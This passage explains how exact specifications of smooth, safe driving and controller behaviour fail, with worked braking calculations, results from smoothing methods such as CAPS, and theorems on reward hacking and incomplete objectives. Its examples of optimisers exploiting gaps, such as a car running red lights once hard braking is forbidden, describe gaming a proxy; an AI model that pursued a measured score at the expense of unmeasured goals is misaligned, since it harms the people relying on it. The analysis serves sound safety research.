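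The formula rightly forbids a car to brake hard because a shadow looks like a pedestrian in one camera frame, but it permits the same mistake if the false report outlasts the delay. Suppose the delay is one second and a metal sign above the road causes a false radar report for two seconds. The car could make a full emergency stop, then release the brake and slam it on again for as long as the report continued. The weaving car satisfies the formula vacuously, because it never makes a sharp manoeuvre. The formula also forbids the car to brake hard immediately for a real child, which would be sound behaviour.

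### Staying close to human driving

The last candidate avoids defining erratic motion at all and refers to recordings of people:

min_{h ∈ D(s)} ‖u − h‖ ≤ δ

D(s) is the set of commands that human drivers gave in recorded situations similar to s, and δ is a tolerance. The formula requires the car's command u to lie within δ of at least one command in D(s). It rules out the rapid twitching of the wheel that no human driver produces.

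Comparing the car with recorded human drivers rules out a slow weave only if engineers compare stretches of ten seconds or more, which would show that people do not weave like this for an hour. At any single moment, the weaving car is a little off centre and steering gently, as human drivers often are. Moment-by-moment comparison also lets a car combine incompatible behaviour from different drivers. If half the recorded drivers overtake a cyclist and half wait behind her, a car that changes its mind every second still meets the requirement, because it matches some of the drivers at each moment.

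The formula also forbids sound behaviour that has no human precedent. For example, it forbids a car to stop when another vehicle warns it by radio about a hidden child, because the recorded drivers had no such warning and drove on. In a situation unlike any in the recordings, D(s) is empty and no command satisfies the formula. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in imitation-trained robots, whose abilities depend on the coverage and quality of the recorded data.

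Staying near the recordings can still work well. Yu and colleagues froze a controller trained by imitation. Further training adjusted only a compact internal signal from which the controller generated its movements. On four real handling tasks, the average success rate rose by 33.7 percentage points, and the movements had low acceleration and jerk without an explicit smoothness rule. The method assumes that the recordings already contain every movement the robot needs.

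### An emergency stop under several rules

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The figures below are calculated, not measured, and assume a dry road, no steering, and brakes that reach full strength at once unless a delay or jerk limit applies.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at b needs v²/2b metres to stop. If an obstacle is d metres away and d is less than the stopping distance, the car hits it at √(v² − 2bd). Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 40 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres, with 15 to spare. Under a comfort limit of 3 m/s², it needs 400/6, or about 67 metres, and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 240) ≈ 12.6 m/s. If it spends one second confirming the hazard before braking, it travels 20 metres in that time, then brakes at 8 m/s² over the remaining 20 and hits the obstacle at √(400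 − 320) ≈ 8.9 m/s.

A limit on jerk causes a collision even if the car is eventually allowed to brake at full strength. With jerk limited to 4 m/s³, braking takes two seconds to reach 8 m/s². By then the car has travelled 34.7 metres and is still moving at 12 m/s. Full braking over the last 5.3 metres slows it only to 7.7 m/s before the collision.

| Rule | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle | Share of the original energy left |
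|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² at once | 25 m | stops in time | 0% |
| Jerk limit of 4 m/s³, then 8 m/s² | 44 m | 7.7 m/s | 15% |
| One-second delay, then 8 m/s² | 45 m | 8.9 m/s | 20% |
| Comfort limit of 3 m/s² | 67 m | 12.6 m/s | 40% |
| One-second delay, then 3 m/s² | 87 m | 16.7 m/s | 70% |

The car complies with its rule in every row that ends in a collision. It can stop within 40 metres under any limit of at least 5 m/s², or after any delay of up to 0.75 seconds followed by full braking. A specifier who tested a half-second delay in this scenario would find no problem, but tightening the rule to require a one-second delay would cause a crash at 32 km/h.

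The other two formulas give no single figure. If the obstacle appears suddenly, the state changes a lot, so a Lipschitz bound may allow a large change in the command. The limit on departures from human driving allows full braking if the recordings include emergency stops, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

### What smoothing did to learned controllers

Researchers have tested the limit on changes of command and the Lipschitz bound on many controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. Such controllers often flick their commands rapidly back and forth. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) introduced the method from which most later work descends in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. They call it CAPS, for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. Training normally maximises a measure of performance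 J, and CAPS maximises this instead:

J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̃_t)‖

The first penalty grows with the difference between successive commands. The second compares the commands in the current state and in a randomly chosen nearby state, s̃_t. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how much each penalty counts. Both penalties are soft versions of formulas above, because the controller may still make a large jump if the reward outweighs the penalty. Training also doesn't prove a Lipschitz bound, because CAPS only samples states. Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks in general.

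To measure smoothness, Mysore and colleagues split the commands into waves of different frequencies, multiply the height of each wave by its frequency and average the results. A lower score means smoother commands. A wave that repeats every ten seconds counts one-fiftieth as much as an equally tall wave that repeats five times a second, so weaving would barely raise the car's score.

On a real drone, Mysore and colleagues compared CAPS with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to make it smooth with an elaborate reward. CAPS cut the oscillation score by 96 per cent and the average current from 22.87 to 4.86 amperes. The average error in following the pilot's commands rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which they consider acceptable for flight. When they used only the comparison of nearby states, the error was 14.85 degrees per second. They also tried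 a simpler remedy, filtering the commands of a finished controller. On a simple test problem, filters caused overshoot and in one case a complete loss of control, because the network had not learned to control a system with a filter in it.

Lee and colleagues found that CAPS can smooth too much. When they trained a controller for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS reduced the reward by 22 per cent. Their own method, Grad-CAPS, penalises reversals by comparing successive changes, and it divides by the net change so that the penalty does not simply favour small commands. It kept the full reward on Half-Cheetah but removed much less of the fluctuation than CAPS did. On a simulated racing car, it gave the smoothest steering and the highest reward, though on only one track.

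Later methods changed which states count as similar, or how training weighs smoothness against the task. Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. Across six simulated tasks, it reduced oscillation by an average of 43.3 per cent with one common training algorithm and 27.9 per cent with another. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) computes one adjustment of the network to improve task performance and another to improve smoothness, then removes the part of the smoothness adjustment that works against the task. It reduced oscillation in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm. The table includes results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Oscillation scores are comparable only within a row.

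| Test | Oscillation before and after | Task performance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mysore and colleagues, CAPS on a real drone | 4.3 → 0.16 (−96%) | error of 5.19 → 9.28 degrees per second |
| Lee and colleagues, CAPS on Half-Cheetah | 6.76 → 4.11 (−39%) | reward of 13,060 → 10,126 (−22%) |
| Lee and colleagues, Grad-CAPS on Half-Cheetah | 6.76 → 6.08 (−10%) | reward of 13,060 → 13,092 |
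| Lee and colleagues, Grad-CAPS on the racing car | 0.35 → 0.08 (−77%) | reward of 917 → 942 (+3%) |
| Kwak and Hwang, ASAP on Hopper | 1.709 → 0.179 (−90%) | reward of 2,902 → 2,691 (−7%) |
| Ko and colleagues, DAMPER on Hopper | 3.061 → 0.240 (−92%) | reward of 3,604 → 3,078 (−15%) |
| Ko and colleagues, DAMPER on Hopper without its protection for the task | 3.061 → 0.053 (−98%) | reward of 3,604 → 317 (−91%) |

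The 7 per cent loss is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may be chance, though Kwak and Hwang attribute it to excessive smoothing where the robot has to change its actions rapidly. The loss in the last row is clearly not chance. When Ko and colleagues kept the part of the smoothness adjustment that opposed the task, instead of removing it, they got the smoothest Hopper of all. It would rank first under a specification that scored only smoothness, but it earned less than a tenth of the original reward.

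*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness, the policy's capacity to respond differently in different states. Smoothing the policy everywhere reduces that capacity. Kobayashi and Yamanaka improve an earlier method that applies a Lipschitz bound only in the region between one state and the next. That method averaged its penalty over all the data, so a controller could be smooth on average and still jump in a few states. Because a Lipschitz bound concerns the worst case, the new version gives the worst cases more weight. As the penalty increased on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for speed, the robot moved more smoothly and received less reward, though it could still walk at every setting.

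Smoother control does not always reduce performance. Kobayashi and Yamanaka also tested a real four-legged robot, which walked more smoothly and used less energy while following speed commands about as well as before. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell over with the ordinary controller but not with the smoothed one. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026) describes a driving task in which rapid steering oscillations make the car wobble out of its lane, so smoother steering directly improves the result.

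The best penalty depends on what people want from the machine. In tests of a humanoid robot on 4,319 recorded movements, *Athena-WBC* (2026) found that CAPS most improved how well the robot followed the movements, while Grad-CAPS suppressed rapid changes more consistently. A smoothness penalty was not enough for good driving in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025). It removed abrupt and oscillating sideways movements, but the car still changed lanes less comfortably and consistently than one that chose among whole manoeuvres.

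All these methods except the choice among manoeuvres make oscillation less rewarding without forbidding it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead enforce their comfort limits strictly. Their simulated car chooses among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. Clipping every choice to the limit would make many of them identical at high speed, because the permitted range of steering shrinks with the square of the speed, and the car would lose fine control. They therefore recalculate the permitted range at every step and spread the 91 choices across it. This kept violations below 1 per cent, and the car navigated better than with the simpler limits. But a strict comfort limit also applies in an emergency, when a penalty would have let the car brake harder in exchange for a lower reward.

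### Combining the formulas

Requiring all five formulas at once shrinks the gap. A twitching wheel fails the limit on changes of command, and hard braking for a momentary shadow fails the confirmation rule. The slow weave may still pass all five if the car is compared with human drivers only at single moments. An engineer could add a rule against weaving, such as letting the car reverse its sideways direction at most once in ten seconds on a straight, clear road. But that rule would also forbid the car from correcting its course repeatedly in gusty wind.

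The over-restriction grows too. In the emergency stop, the delay and the comfort limit together produced the worst collision in the table. Engineers get a much better result by joining the two rules with "or" (∨):

□ (|a| ≤ 3 ∨ (|a| ≤ 8 ∧ ⊟_[0,1] H))

The car may brake gently at any time, and hard once the sensors have reported a hazard for one second. Suppose it brakes at 3 m/s² while it checks. It covers 18.5 metres in that second and slows to 17 m/s. It then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after another 18.1 metres, 3.4 metres short of the obstacle. A false alarm causes one second of mild braking. Combining the formulas is an improvement, but the new formula only permits the car to brake, so a further rule has to require it.

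Someone still has to write the exceptions, since none of them follows from the five formulas or the smoothing experiments. If the child is 26 metres away instead of 40, immediate hard braking stops the car one metre short of her, but under the combined formula the car hits her at 13 m/s. The delay therefore needs an exemption for hazards too close to allow it. On ice the car cannot brake at 8 m/s², so the threshold for "too close" has to account for the road surface. With a lorry close behind, hard braking may be right for a child and wrong for a squirrel, but the formula contains only H, which does not distinguish them. Swerving needs its own exemption from the sideways limits, on condition that the next lane is clear.

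## Mathematical results on tightening an incomplete specification

Adding a condition to a specification only removes behaviours from the permitted set, so it cannot enlarge the gap. A stricter rule can still make behaviour worse, or seem to open a new gap. For example, when the emergency-stop rule required a one-second delay before hard braking, a car that would have stopped in time hit the obstacle.

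### Four ways a stricter rule can make behaviour worse

Forbidding one bad behaviour can make a machine that searches for the best score move to the worst behaviour still permitted. Suppose a planning program always picks the fastest drive that its rules allow. On one trip, braking late and hard takes 20 minutes, running two red lights takes 21, and driving gently takes 23. At first the car brakes late, which frightens its passengers but hurts nobody. Engineers then forbid hard braking, and the car starts running red lights. The gap in the rules has shrunk from two bad behaviours to one, but the car now drives more dangerously.

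A machine has finite computing power and its builders have finite time, so a stricter demand on one quality can draw effort away from qualities that nobody measures. The specification always permitted neglect of those qualities, but before the stricter demand, nobody had a reason to neglect them.

Sometimes a narrow property replaces a broad one instead of being added to it. A regulator might replace "must not behave erratically" with "at most one hard-braking event per 100 kilometres" because inspectors can check the second. The new rule permits weaving, which the old one excluded, however vaguely. The permitted set therefore gains members and the gap grows, though people may call the change tightening because the new rule is stricter about braking. The gap would not have grown if the regulator had kept both requirements.

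Finally, the new condition may forbid a behaviour that was preventing harm. A rule against crossing the centre line stops a car from passing a cyclist at a safe distance. If the car also has a deadline to meet, it may pass her too closely. The one-second delay caused harm in the same way, by forbidding the braking that would have prevented it.

### Sharing a fixed budget

The effect of limited effort needs no bad intentions, as a small calculation shows. A team has 12 weeks to divide among smooth braking (x weeks), steady steering (y weeks) and predictable behaviour at junctions (z weeks). The value of the result is

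√x + √y + √z

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first week spent on braking adds 1 to the value and the ninth adds only 0.17, so the best plan is an even split.

A regulator then requires at least eight weeks on braking. The team does the best it can and divides the other four weeks equally. After complaints about steering, the regulator also requires at least four weeks on it, which leaves no time for junctions.

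| Requirement | Braking | Steering | Junctions | Total value | Value of braking and steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| x ≥ 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 4.24 |
| x ≥ 8 and y ≥ 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

The team shares everyone's goals and makes the best available choice each time, so nobody is gaming the rules. Yet the total value falls by almost a fifth, even though an inspector who checks only braking and steering sees an improvement after each new requirement.

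### Paying for what people can measure

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication.

Their clearest theorem concerns a homeowner and a building contractor. The contractor devotes attention t₁ to things that nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over details, and t₂ to things that the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time. The homeowner pays αx + β, where x is the measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

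- The contractor's private cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so an hour of one kind of work costs him as much as an hour of the other.
- He is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus.
- The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if t₁ is zero. Otherwise, more of either kind of attention makes it more valuable.

Under these assumptions the best bonus rate is zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable. With no bonus, the contractor does as much work as he is willing to do anyway and divides it as the homeowner asks, because he doesn't mind how it is divided. With any positive bonus, an hour of measured work pays more than an hour of unmeasured work and takes the same effort. He therefore puts all his attention into finishing on time, t₁ falls to zero and the job becomes worthless. A negative bonus makes him abandon the measured work, which is also worse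 than dividing his time sensibly.

Even a tiny bonus has this drastic effect, because the model treats the two kinds of attention as perfectly interchangeable. A real contractor who took pride in his work would not abandon it for a few pounds. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a more general case, using the teachers. If teachers put some effort into both tasks, the best bonus for the measured one has the same sign as

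B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. When effort on one task leaves a teacher with less energy for the other, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, and may be negative. When teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger. The damage from measuring one quality therefore depends on whether work on it helps or hinders work on the others.

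The theory fits some business practice. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. They argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a sales bonus might let it decline. The pattern could have other causes.

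Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the argument over to AI systems. Their system divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, of which an evaluator checks only K. Each quality i has a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluator gives each checked quality a weight rᵢ. The system behaves as if the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a checked quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unchecked one.

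Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to preferences the system absorbed in training. Wang and Huang prove that unchecked qualities never receive more than the ideal amount of effort, and receive strictly less if every quality receives some effort. This is because the unchecked qualities count for least relative to their true weights, so if one of them received more than its ideal amount, every other quality would have to as well, and the total would exceed the budget.

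For the team with 12 weeks, let λ be ½ and all the weights be 1. If the evaluator checks only braking, the team spends 8 weeks on braking and 2 each on steering and junctions, for a value of 5.66. If the evaluator also checks steering, the team spends about 5.3 weeks each on braking and steering and 1.3 on junctions, for a value of 5.77. The extra check improves the overall result but reduces the time spent on junctions by a third.

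Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of finite evaluation, not a bug that engineers can correct. But an unavoidable distortion can still be small. With λ at 0.1 and two qualities checked, the team achieves 5.99 out of a possible 6. The theorem also assumes that total effort is fixed, so it leaves out the main benefit of evaluation, which is getting people or machines to make an effort at all.

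They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the proportion of qualities checked falls towards zero. This follows from their assumptions. They then conclude that distortion must increase, which would follow only if distortion always rose as coverage fell, and they have not shown that. In the budget example with λ at ½, checking one quality out of three loses 5.7 per cent of the achievable value, but checking one out of 100 loses only 0.5 per cent. The system undervalues the other 99 equally, so it still divides most of its effort sensibly.

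### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete objective leads to unlimited harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The true value U increases with every attribute, and the robot's objective increases with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum. The robot changes the world step by step, and the value of its objective approaches the highest possible.

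Their first theorem states that if the robot settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by moving some resources from an unmentioned attribute to one it is scored on. A robot that divides the 12 weeks to maximise √x + √y spends six on braking, six on steering and none on junctions, which lowers the true value from 6 to 4.90.

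It can fall no further because time spent on junctions cannot go below zero. But some attributes can keep getting worse. Suppose the true value is √x + z, where x + z = 12 and z can be negative, but the robot's objective is to maximize x alone. When x reaches 100, z is −88 and the true value is −78. When x reaches 10,000, the true value is −9,888.

The second theorem gives the general conditions for such a collapse. For every level u, the possible states with a value of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. At least one unmentioned attribute must also have a low enough minimum. Optimizing any incomplete objective then eventually lowers the value to u or below, however low u is.

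To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the states with a value of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of these states scores at least as high as the others on the robot's objective. But taking a little from an unmentioned attribute in that state and adding to a mentioned one gives a higher score. The best scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually leave them. They also prove the converse, that if the compactness condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without the value collapsing for good.

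The theorem still applies when the objective includes more attributes, as long as one is missing. It does not show that a longer list is worse than a shorter one, or how soon the losses begin. In the paper's example of a system that recommends online content, people care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. The true value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

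Listing every quality doesn't remove the danger either, if the objective gets the trade-offs wrong. The objective 2x + y + z rewards all three of the team's qualities, but a week spent on braking always scores twice as much as a week spent on either of the others, so the best score comes from spending all 12 weeks on braking. The true value is then 3.46, lower than the 4.90 from the objective that ignored junctions.

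*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version, partly in response to Neth's critique that real objectives may simplify what people want without leaving anything out. An allocation is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible states are bounded, maximizing some objective that rises with every attribute lowers the true value to a given level η or below if and only if some efficient allocation has a true value that low. This holds because the objective's trade-offs can be chosen so that it peaks at any given efficient allocation.

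Cross and colleagues also consider testing an objective before anyone relies on it. Suppose the test guarantees that the machine's objective is almost the same as the true one in all but a tiny fraction of situations. In a continuous world, some catastrophic objective will pass this test, however strict it is. To construct one, they copy the true objective and add a very narrow spike at the worst state. Their railway example has two switches, so four settings. The faulty objective gives the correct value to three of them and the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

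These results prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural objectives that pass a strong test to be good.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information a designer would have to supply, measured in bits as the mutual information between the true objective and the proxy. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes is safe only if the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions; a humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, will probably just fall over. They also show that a proxy that would otherwise be catastrophic can produce valuable results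 if the system's capability is suitably limited. The danger thus comes from combining an incomplete specification with a powerful search, though whether real environments satisfy their conditions is open to dispute.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Given how badly an incomplete objective can fail, designers would like to know which proxies are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a strict test. Let J₁(π) be the average total that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) its total under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

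J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Narrowing the proxy from two rooms to one makes it unsafe, just as replacing "not erratic" with a limit on hard braking does.

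Even the two-room proxy is safe only when the robot cannot choose at random whether to clean a room. If the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else, it scores one half on average under both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true value.

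Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. A simple version of the proof mixes two policies. Suppose the two reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same score. Then one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average reward rises steadily under both functions.

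Any other policy therefore matches the mixture with p = a under the true reward, and the mixture with p = b under the proxy. If a and b differ, the mixture with p halfway between them is better than the policy under one function and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So a equals b for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies identically. These mixtures require memory, because the robot tosses a coin at the start and has to remember the result. For robots without memory, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the fact that the average reward depends linearly on how often the robot takes each action in each state.

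The result still holds if we consider only policies that are near-optimal or nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite set of policies in which at least two are genuinely different, because every such set has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant.

The definition is probably too strict for practical use, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter that pair, so a hackable proxy can still work well. For example, a robot that fully optimises the two-room proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom every time, which is a good result, so it doesn't matter that the proxy misranks incomplete cleaning. The theorem is also limited to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend on the current state and action.

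*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker test. The designer picks a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. The proxy counts as hackable only if optimising it can give a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The two-room proxy passes, because optimising it gets at least two rooms clean, while the attic-only proxy still fails. This test therefore separates a useful simplification from a dangerous one even when the robot can act randomly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar definition to prove that optimising its repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy, though this guarantees little if the reference policy is poor.

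### A claimed proof that "harm" cannot be specified

Everything so far has assumed that a true objective exists and asked what happens when the specification misses part of it. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that a specification of harm must always miss something. The definitions are as follows:

- O is the true classification, which labels every possible state as harmful or not harmful.
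- I is the information contained in the specification.
- H(O) is the entropy of O, meaning the average number of bits needed to resolve the uncertainty about it.
- I(O;I) is the mutual information, meaning the number of those bits that the specification supplies.

Young's theorem states that I(O;I) < H(O) whenever O is "external" to the specification.

Information theory already guarantees that I(O;I) can never exceed H(O). The theorem adds only that the two are never equal, so the specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. In the proof, Young argues that because O is external, it contains information the specification lacks, and so no specification can be perfect.

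If "external" means "containing information that the specification lacks", the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means only that something outside the specification determines what counts as harm, the argument's first step is false. For example, the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a note that correctly records the result supplies that whole bit, even though the coin is external to the note. O only sorts states into two groups, much as a border assigns each town to one of two countries. A map can show which country every town belongs to even though, as Young notes in comparing a specification to a map, it cannot contain everything about the territory.

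Young also supports a conjecture with a second argument, about the ambiguity of words. Young defines the "semantic entropy" of a word as −Σ P(m) log P(m), where P(m) is the probability of each meaning m. If half of all people take "harm" to mean only physical injury and half include distress, its semantic entropy is one bit. Young infers that no formal system can guarantee agreement with O when this entropy is above zero. This means inferring that I(O;I) is smaller than H(O) because H(O) is positive, and the coin is again a counterexample. Disagreement about "harm" is a real difficulty, and someone has to choose between the meanings, but a specification could in principle record that choice completely.

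Young also proposes I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety. This ratio reflects how often a specification is right, but not how much its mistakes matter. If about half of all situations are harmful and the specification misclassifies one in a million, the ratio is above 0.999, even if the misclassified situations include a nuclear war.

Young concedes that the proof relies on challengeable assumptions about formal systems and external reference. Without them, the proof shows only that a specification that leaves doubt about what is harmful does not settle what is harmful. Perhaps nobody will ever write a complete specification of harm, but open texture and unstated exceptions are better reasons to think so than this theorem. Marklund and colleagues use mutual information more productively by estimating how many bits a designer needs rather than assuming that some are always missing.

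### When tightening is harmless

Proving an additional property of a finished program cannot make the program worse, because the proof does not change what the program does. Adding a condition to a specification also never makes the worst permitted behaviour worse, provided that some behaviour is still permitted, so anyone who relies only on a worst-case guarantee loses nothing. The specification already allowed the car to run red lights before the rule against hard braking was added, so the worst case stayed the same even though the car's actual behaviour changed.

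Without any optimisation pressure, forbidding bad behaviour usually helps. A machine that picks at random among three permitted behaviours worth 10, 8 and 3 averages 7, and forbidding the worst one raises the average to 9. Forbidding a behaviour lowers the average only if that behaviour was better than the average of those that remain.

A condition added to an optimising machine's specification should remove only unacceptable behaviour, and the best-scoring behaviour left should be no worse than the one the machine chose before. Whether this holds can depend on the order in which engineers add rules. If they first forbid running red lights, the car continues to brake late. When they then forbid hard braking, it drives gently and arrives in 23 minutes. If they forbid hard braking first, the car runs red lights until they add the other rule.

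When effort is limited, a requirement does no harm if the team would have met it anyway, such as four weeks on braking. A stricter requirement can still improve the result if the team also gets more resources. With 16 weeks instead of 12, the team can spend eight weeks on braking and four on each of the other qualities, for a value of 6.83. Tightening is also safer when work on the measured quality makes work on the others easier, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's general case.

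The effect of optimising a proxy score depends largely on how its errors behave at the extremes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and examines how the average value of the goal changes as one selects for higher proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws on results for particular families of probability distributions, which suggest that optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme discrepancies become relatively more common. For example, a car with an extremely high smoothness score may drive extremely smoothly, or its score may contain an extremely large error, and the distributions determine which is more likely.

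Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which an incomplete objective still produces real gains. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and the objective values the mentioned ones correctly, any gain in its score is a gain in true value. This is hard to arrange because the robot has to protect things that nobody listed. Alternatively, people can let the robot take small steps towards whatever they currently care about most, and revise the objective after each step. This works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

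## The record of formal methods: road rules, verified software and synthesised controllers

For decades, people have written exact specifications of road rules, compilers, network protocols and robot controllers. Their experience shows which of the difficulties described so far matter in practice and how much careful work can reduce them.

### Road rules in temporal logic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic. They gave every rule the form

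□ (premise → conclusion)

The premise says when the rule applies, and exceptions enter it as negations. German law bans passing on the right, for example, but not in dense traffic or from an acceleration lane. The premise therefore requires that traffic is not dense and that the car is not in such a lane. One of the shortest formulas is

□ (lane change → safe distance to the vehicle behind)

Esterle and colleagues had to put numbers on several vague words in the law. The law requires an overtaking driver to be substantially faster than the vehicle being overtaken. German courts have set the minimum speed difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other. The law does not define "dense" traffic, so they treated traffic as dense when a car had at least eight others within 20 metres.

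The law tells an overtaking driver to move back to the right as soon as possible. When Esterle and colleagues formalised this, they relaxed it to a rule against moving back before the distance is safe. This opened a gap, because a car can satisfy the relaxed rule by staying in the left lane long after it could safely move back. The separate duty to keep right would prohibit this, but they left formalising that duty to later work. The translation also exposed a conflict in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, yet drivers must take turns merging where a lane ends, and the law does not say that the second rule is an exception to the first.

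The researchers then replayed recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China and checked each vehicle against the formulas. German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

Drivers may break the law that often, or the formulas may be stricter than the law. The recordings contain no legal verdicts, so they cannot settle this. Esterle and colleagues wanted lawyers to check their reading of the law, and had not yet looked systematically for false alarms and missed violations. But the test helped them find errors in their definitions. It also suggests how much over-restriction to expect. A driverless car that strictly obeyed the lane-change formula would refuse about a quarter of the lane changes these drivers made, and might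 wait a long time at the end of a slip road.

The one-in-four figure depends on counting only the moments when the rule applies. A lane change triggers the formula only for an instant, so violations take up almost none of the total driving time, and measured that way the rule can seem to hold nearly always.

### The safe-distance formula

Following distance is among the easiest road rules to make exact, because it depends mostly on physics. A common version of the formula is

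d = v_r·ρ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, ρ its reaction time and b_r its braking rate, while v_f and b_f are the front car's speed and braking rate. The formula takes the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, adds its braking distance, and subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind another at 20 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car takes half a second to react. It needs 15 + 56.25 − 25 = 46.25 metres. The answer changes a good deal with the assumed braking of the car in front:

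| Braking of the car in front | Its stopping distance | Safe distance for the car behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 31 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 46 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 51 m |
| Stops dead, as if it had hit a wall | 0 m | 71 m |

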